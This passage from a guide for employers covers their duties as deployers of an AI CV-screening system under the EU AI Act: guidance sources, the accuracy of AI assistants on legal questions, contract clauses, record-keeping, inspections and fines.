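The guidelines will not be binding, but they could affect fines. Article 99(1) requires member states to take the Commission's guidelines into account when they set and enforce penalties. An employer that followed the guidelines would therefore have a good argument against a severe penalty, even if a court later read Article 26 more strictly.

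On 16 November 2026, the European Commission announced a draft questionnaire for the fundamental rights impact assessment, open for comment until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The draft follows the structure of Article 27(1), and an explanatory notice covers who must do the assessment and when. The Commission also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December to try the draft on one of their own systems. Once the questionnaire is final, a town hall that screens applicants will have to use it. A private employer outside Article 27 could still use the questions.

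Some guidance from public bodies in member states is already available:

- Spain's AESIA published a series of 16 guides in December 2025. Most follow the requirements for providers, but those on human oversight and logs deal with matters that an employer also handles, and the last one explains a set of checklists.
- The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, offers a free desktop program for deployers. As Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, reports, it rates four risk indicators for each right that a system affects.
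- DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, from a Catalan site for data protection officers, combines the data protection and fundamental rights assessments in one 64-page document. After a description of the project and its data processing, it asks whether the organisation needs each assessment at all.

None of these gives a presumption of conformity. The Catalan tools may suit a private employer best, because the employer almost certainly needs a data protection assessment anyway and can add the risks to other rights in the same document.

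An employer can also put a specific question to a national authority or to the Commission's service desk for the Act. Article 70(8) allows national authorities to advise companies, especially smaller ones, on applying the Act. The answer may not be binding, but a dated reply from an authority is good evidence that the employer took the problem seriously.

### Asking an AI assistant instead

Because there is so little official guidance, many employers will probably ask an AI assistant about the Act. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested eight assistants on 110 open questions about it. Five were built for legal or regulatory work, and three were general systems, two of which used GPT-5.5. An answer counted as fully correct only if it met every criterion an expert had written for that question.

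The share of fully correct answers ranged from 62.7% to 90.3%. GPT-5.5 with a simple search of the Act's text reached 89.4%, about the same as the best purpose-built assistants. The range barely changed when the testers told the assistants that their answers might contain hallucinations and asked again.

Questions about deployers were among those the assistants most often got wrong. One was what a deployer must do if it believes a system may present a risk. In 30 of 48 gradings, the answer failed because it left out what kind of risk triggers the duty. An employer that relied on such an answer might suspend its system over a harmless fault.

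Some of the marking is debatable. One question was about a company that wanted to put a high-risk system to a harmless use outside its intended purpose. The expected answer was that the company need not keep logs, and assistants that told it to keep them lost the mark. But classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, so the system is arguably still high-risk and the cautious answer is at least defensible. In two other questions, about whether certain supporting tools are high-risk, the expected answer was a clear "no" and assistants lost marks for "not necessarily". That hedge seems right, because the exemption never covers systems that profile people. Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that these two failures may partly reflect the question writer's preference. Full marks on all three questions would raise an assistant's score by less than 3 percentage points, so most of the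 failures are still real errors.

The test also used the law as it stood on 1 May 2026. Two of the ten questions failed most often concern provisions that the July amendments changed, including the cut-off date for systems already on the market. The expected answer on the cut-off date is now wrong by 16 months, so an assistant that gave it would mislead an employer.

Newer models may do better, but a reader can't recognise a bad answer by its style. The graders found the tone suitable in 99.2% of cases, including those where the answer got the law wrong. An employer can sensibly use an assistant to find the relevant paragraph, then read that paragraph in a consolidated text from after July 2026. The employer's file should cite the paragraph rather than the assistant's answer.

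### Clauses to put in the contract

Much of the evidence has to come from the software firm, so the employer needs a contractual right to it. In March 2025, a group of public buyers supported by the Commission published the current EU model contractual AI clauses, which have a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version makes many of the Act's requirements for providers, such as those on documentation, logs and accuracy, contractual obligations to the customer.

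The clauses are voluntary and intended for public bodies, but a private employer can adapt them. The employer should check the clauses' references to the Act, because they predate the July 2026 amendments. The clauses leave payment, liability and acceptance of the product to the main contract, so an employer that wants to test the screening system before paying for it must write the test and its pass mark into that contract.

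The contract for a variable system needs further terms. The firm should declare, for each version, how often two runs on the same CV differ by more than a stated number of points. The employer needs permission to resubmit CVs for testing and to show the results to an authority, because a confidentiality clause could otherwise cause a dispute during an inspection. The employer also needs the right to export the logs before the contract ends.

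The contract should also cover suspension. If the employer has to stop using the system because of a suspected risk, it may still owe the subscription fee while its recruiters read every CV themselves. A clause that pauses the fee would remove one reason to delay the suspension.

### The employer's file

The table sets out a file for the CV-screening employer. The people and intervals in it are suggestions, except where the last column lists a legal duty.

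| Duty | Record that proves it | Who keeps it | When to renew it | Required or prudent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the instructions, 26(1) | Dated copy of the instructions with version number, and a list of the employer's settings | HR systems manager | At every new version | Prudent |
| Follow the instructions, 26(1) | Acceptance test, with the numbers of CVs and runs | HR analyst | Before first use and after a change of model or prompt | Prudent |
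| Assign competent oversight, 26(2) | Roster of overseers, with their training, powers and time for the task | Head of recruitment | When staff change, and at least yearly | Prudent |
| Assign competent oversight, 26(2) | Register of interventions | Recruiters | At each review | Prudent |
| Control input data, 26(4) | Final job description and a check of the file conversion | Recruiter in charge of the vacancy | For each vacancy | Prudent |
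| Monitor the system, 26(5) | Results of the monthly check, alarm limits and responses | HR analyst | Monthly | Prudent |
| Act on risks and incidents, 26(5) | Notifications sent, and a note of who decided what and why | Compliance officer | At each event | Notifications required, note prudent |
| Keep logs, 26(6) | Logs with the system version for every run | IT department, or the provider by contract | Continuously, keeping each entry at least six months | Required if the employer controls the logs |
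| Inform workers, 26(7) | Notice to staff and their representatives | HR department | Before first use and when the use changes | Notice required, copy prudent |
| Assess data protection risks, 26(9) | Data protection impact assessment that uses the instructions | Data protection officer | When the risk changes | Required with the GDPR |
| Inform applicants, 26(11) | Dated image of the application page | Recruitment team | When the page changes | Notice required, copy prudent |
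| Explain decisions, 86 | Request, explanation and the run relied on | HR department | At each request | Explanation required, copy prudent |
| Support for several duties | Questions to the supplier, its answers and update notices | Purchasing department | At each update and contract renewal | Prudent |

Article 26 mainly requires conduct, so most of these records are prudent but not mandatory. The GDPR is stricter because its Article 5(2) requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply with its principles, while Article 26 of the AI Act contains no such sentence. An employer with excellent oversight would not breach Article 26(2) just because it had no roster. But it would have to convince an authority through interviews, perhaps a year after the recruiters concerned had left.

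Each record should include the version numbers of the system and the instructions. Otherwise the employer may have a test report from January and a log from March but be unable to show that both concern the same software.

The deployer should record the limits of its acceptance test. For the invented test of 200 CVs described earlier, an accurate entry would be "consistent with the declared 90%, but too small to confirm it". An entry of "accuracy confirmed" would overstate the result, and an inspector could discover this by doing the calculation.

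The register of interventions needs to include the CVs whose scores recruiters reviewed and left unchanged. Otherwise, an authority can't tell whether twelve overruled scores came from 40 reviewed CVs or 4,000. If the register shows no interventions for a year, the system may have worked well or recruiters may not have been checking its scores. Adding a few fictitious CVs with wrong scores would help the employer find out which.

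The monitoring record should include false alarms. For March, the employer might record that six of the 50 scores moved by more than 3 points, that only two did so when the analyst repeated the check the next day, and that it took no further action. Such an entry is more convincing than twelve months of identical ticks because it shows that someone reacted when a result crossed the limit.

The Act sets a minimum retention period only for the logs. The employer can keep test summaries without personal data on file for as long as it uses the system and might face a claim. It should store its own copies, since it may lose access to the supplier's website when the contract ends.

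### When the supplier will not disclose variability

If the software firm replies that scores "may vary" and refuses to give figures, the employer should first ask again in writing, citing the firm's duties to declare accuracy metrics and provide information for interpreting the output. Confidentiality is a weak reason to refuse, because the spread of scores reveals neither the prompt nor the model. If the firm blames the developer of its language model, the employer can point to Article 25(4), which requires a written agreement on the information the firm needs. The July 2026 amendments added breaches of that duty to the list of violations subject to fines.

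The employer can then measure the spread itself, if the contract allows. Its statement to an authority might read like this, with invented figures:

> The supplier has not declared how far scores vary. In January 2028 we scored 50 archived CVs ten times each, and 95% of pairs of scores for the same CV differed by no more than 8 points. Recruiters therefore read every CV that scores between 62 and 78 before we apply the pass mark of 70.

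This shows that the employer found out what it could and changed its procedure to match, but it doesn't fix the supplier's instructions and can't show that a spread of 8 points is acceptable. If the instructions did not allow a pass mark, the employer would also have to stop using one.

Some contracts prohibit customers from testing the product. An employer that accepted such a term and also received no figures would have almost nothing to monitor the scores against, so it is best to decline such a contract before signing. An employer that is already bound could use the system only to set the order in which recruiters read CVs, and have them read a much larger share.

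The employer could also complain to the authority about its supplier. Article 85 allows any person or organisation to complain if they have grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act. The authority can demand the test reports that the employer never saw. Few employers will want a conflict with a company whose software they use every day, but just mentioning a possible complaint may get the supplier to answer.

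### How an inspection might proceed

Suppose the rejected applicant who scored 67 on Tuesday complains to the market surveillance authority in March 2028. Article 26(12), as published on the European Commission's service desk site, requires deployers to cooperate with any action authorities take on the system under the Act, but it does not list what the authorities may ask for. Their powers come mainly from the general market surveillance law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, which Article 74(1) of the AI Act extends to deployers.

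The authority would probably begin with a letter. It can require documents, data and other information about compliance, and it can also inspect the employer's premises without notice. For this applicant, it might ask for:

- the instructions that applied on that Tuesday
- the log of every run on the CV, including Monday's
- the name and training of the recruiter responsible
- the monitoring results for the months before and after
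- the notice that the applicant saw

An employer that claims the exemption for older systems would instead have to start by proving when the system first came onto the market and that its design has not changed significantly since.

The authority can get the technical documentation and test data from the provider and compare them with the employer's logs. If the provider declared that 95% of repeat runs stay within 3 points and the logs show a typical gap of 10 points, the problem probably lies with the provider. The authority would still ask why the employer's monthly check had not detected it.

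Rerunning the CV would help only if the same version of the model were still available. If the firm had since replaced it, the rerun would test a different system, and the authority would have to depend on the logs and earlier test results.

Under the amended Article 77, equality bodies and others that enforce fundamental rights can also obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, which can request them from the employer. If the documents are not enough to establish whether there was a breach, such a body can ask the authority to organise technical tests of the system. EU equality law can also shift the burden of proof to the employer once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination. Records the employer kept as a precaution for the AI Act could then decide a discrimination case for or against the employer.

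Before ordering a measure, the authority must normally give the employer at least ten working days to respond. The authority must also state the exact grounds for the measure in its order. For CV screening, a bank would usually deal with the same authority as other employers, because its financial supervisor takes over only where the use of AI is directly connected with financial services.

It is hard to predict how thorough these inspections will be. At the AI Board's meeting on 18 November 2026, member states' representatives were still exchanging early experience of market surveillance, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

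### Fines

Article 99 caps fines at a fixed amount or a share of worldwide annual turnover, normally whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies. The July 2026 amendments extended this to small mid-caps, except for fines over banned practices. The table compares a large employer with a turnover of €400 million and a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million.

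| Breach | Maximum in Article 99 | Large employer | Small mid-cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banned practices, Article 5 | €35 million or 7% | €35 million | €35 million |
| Deployers' duties, Article 26 | €15 million or 3% | €15 million | €3 million |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to an authority's request | €7.5 million or 1% | €7.5 million | €1 million |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment, Article 27 | None stated | National law | National law |
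| Explanation of decisions, Article 86 | None stated | National law | National law |

The employer can be fined for giving misleading information, so it is risky to write "The system gives consistent results" if nobody has measured how much they vary. It is safer to separate what the supplier declared from what the employer found, and to state how many CVs each figure is based on.

Article 99(4) does not list Article 27 among the breaches it covers, so its maximum fine of €15 million or 3% does not apply to a deployer that skips the Article 27 assessment. The deployer could still be penalised, because Article 99(1) requires member states to lay down penalties for any infringement of the Act by operators. These penalties may include warnings and other non-monetary measures, and they could differ between countries. Each member state also decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies,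 and many of the deployers covered by Article 27 are public.

Different rules apply to the few deployers that the AI Office supervises. It supervises a deployer only if that deployer is also the system's provider or belongs to the provider's group. The same company or group must also have developed the underlying model, or the system must be, or be built into, a very large online platform or search engine. One example would be an AI developer that used its own system to screen its job applicants. Under the new Article 75c, the AI Office can impose fines up to the Article 99(4) maximum for breaching any applicable provision, including those that Article 99(4) does not list. Such a deployer could therefore be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for failing to carry out a required Article 27 assessment. The AI Office can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover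 until a company complies with certain orders.

These are maximum amounts. Under Article 99(7), authorities must consider how serious the breach was, whether it was intentional or negligent, how they learned of it and how well the company cooperated. They must also consider the technical and organisational measures the company had in place. A dated record of tests and decisions can therefore reduce the fine even when an employer has breached Article 26.
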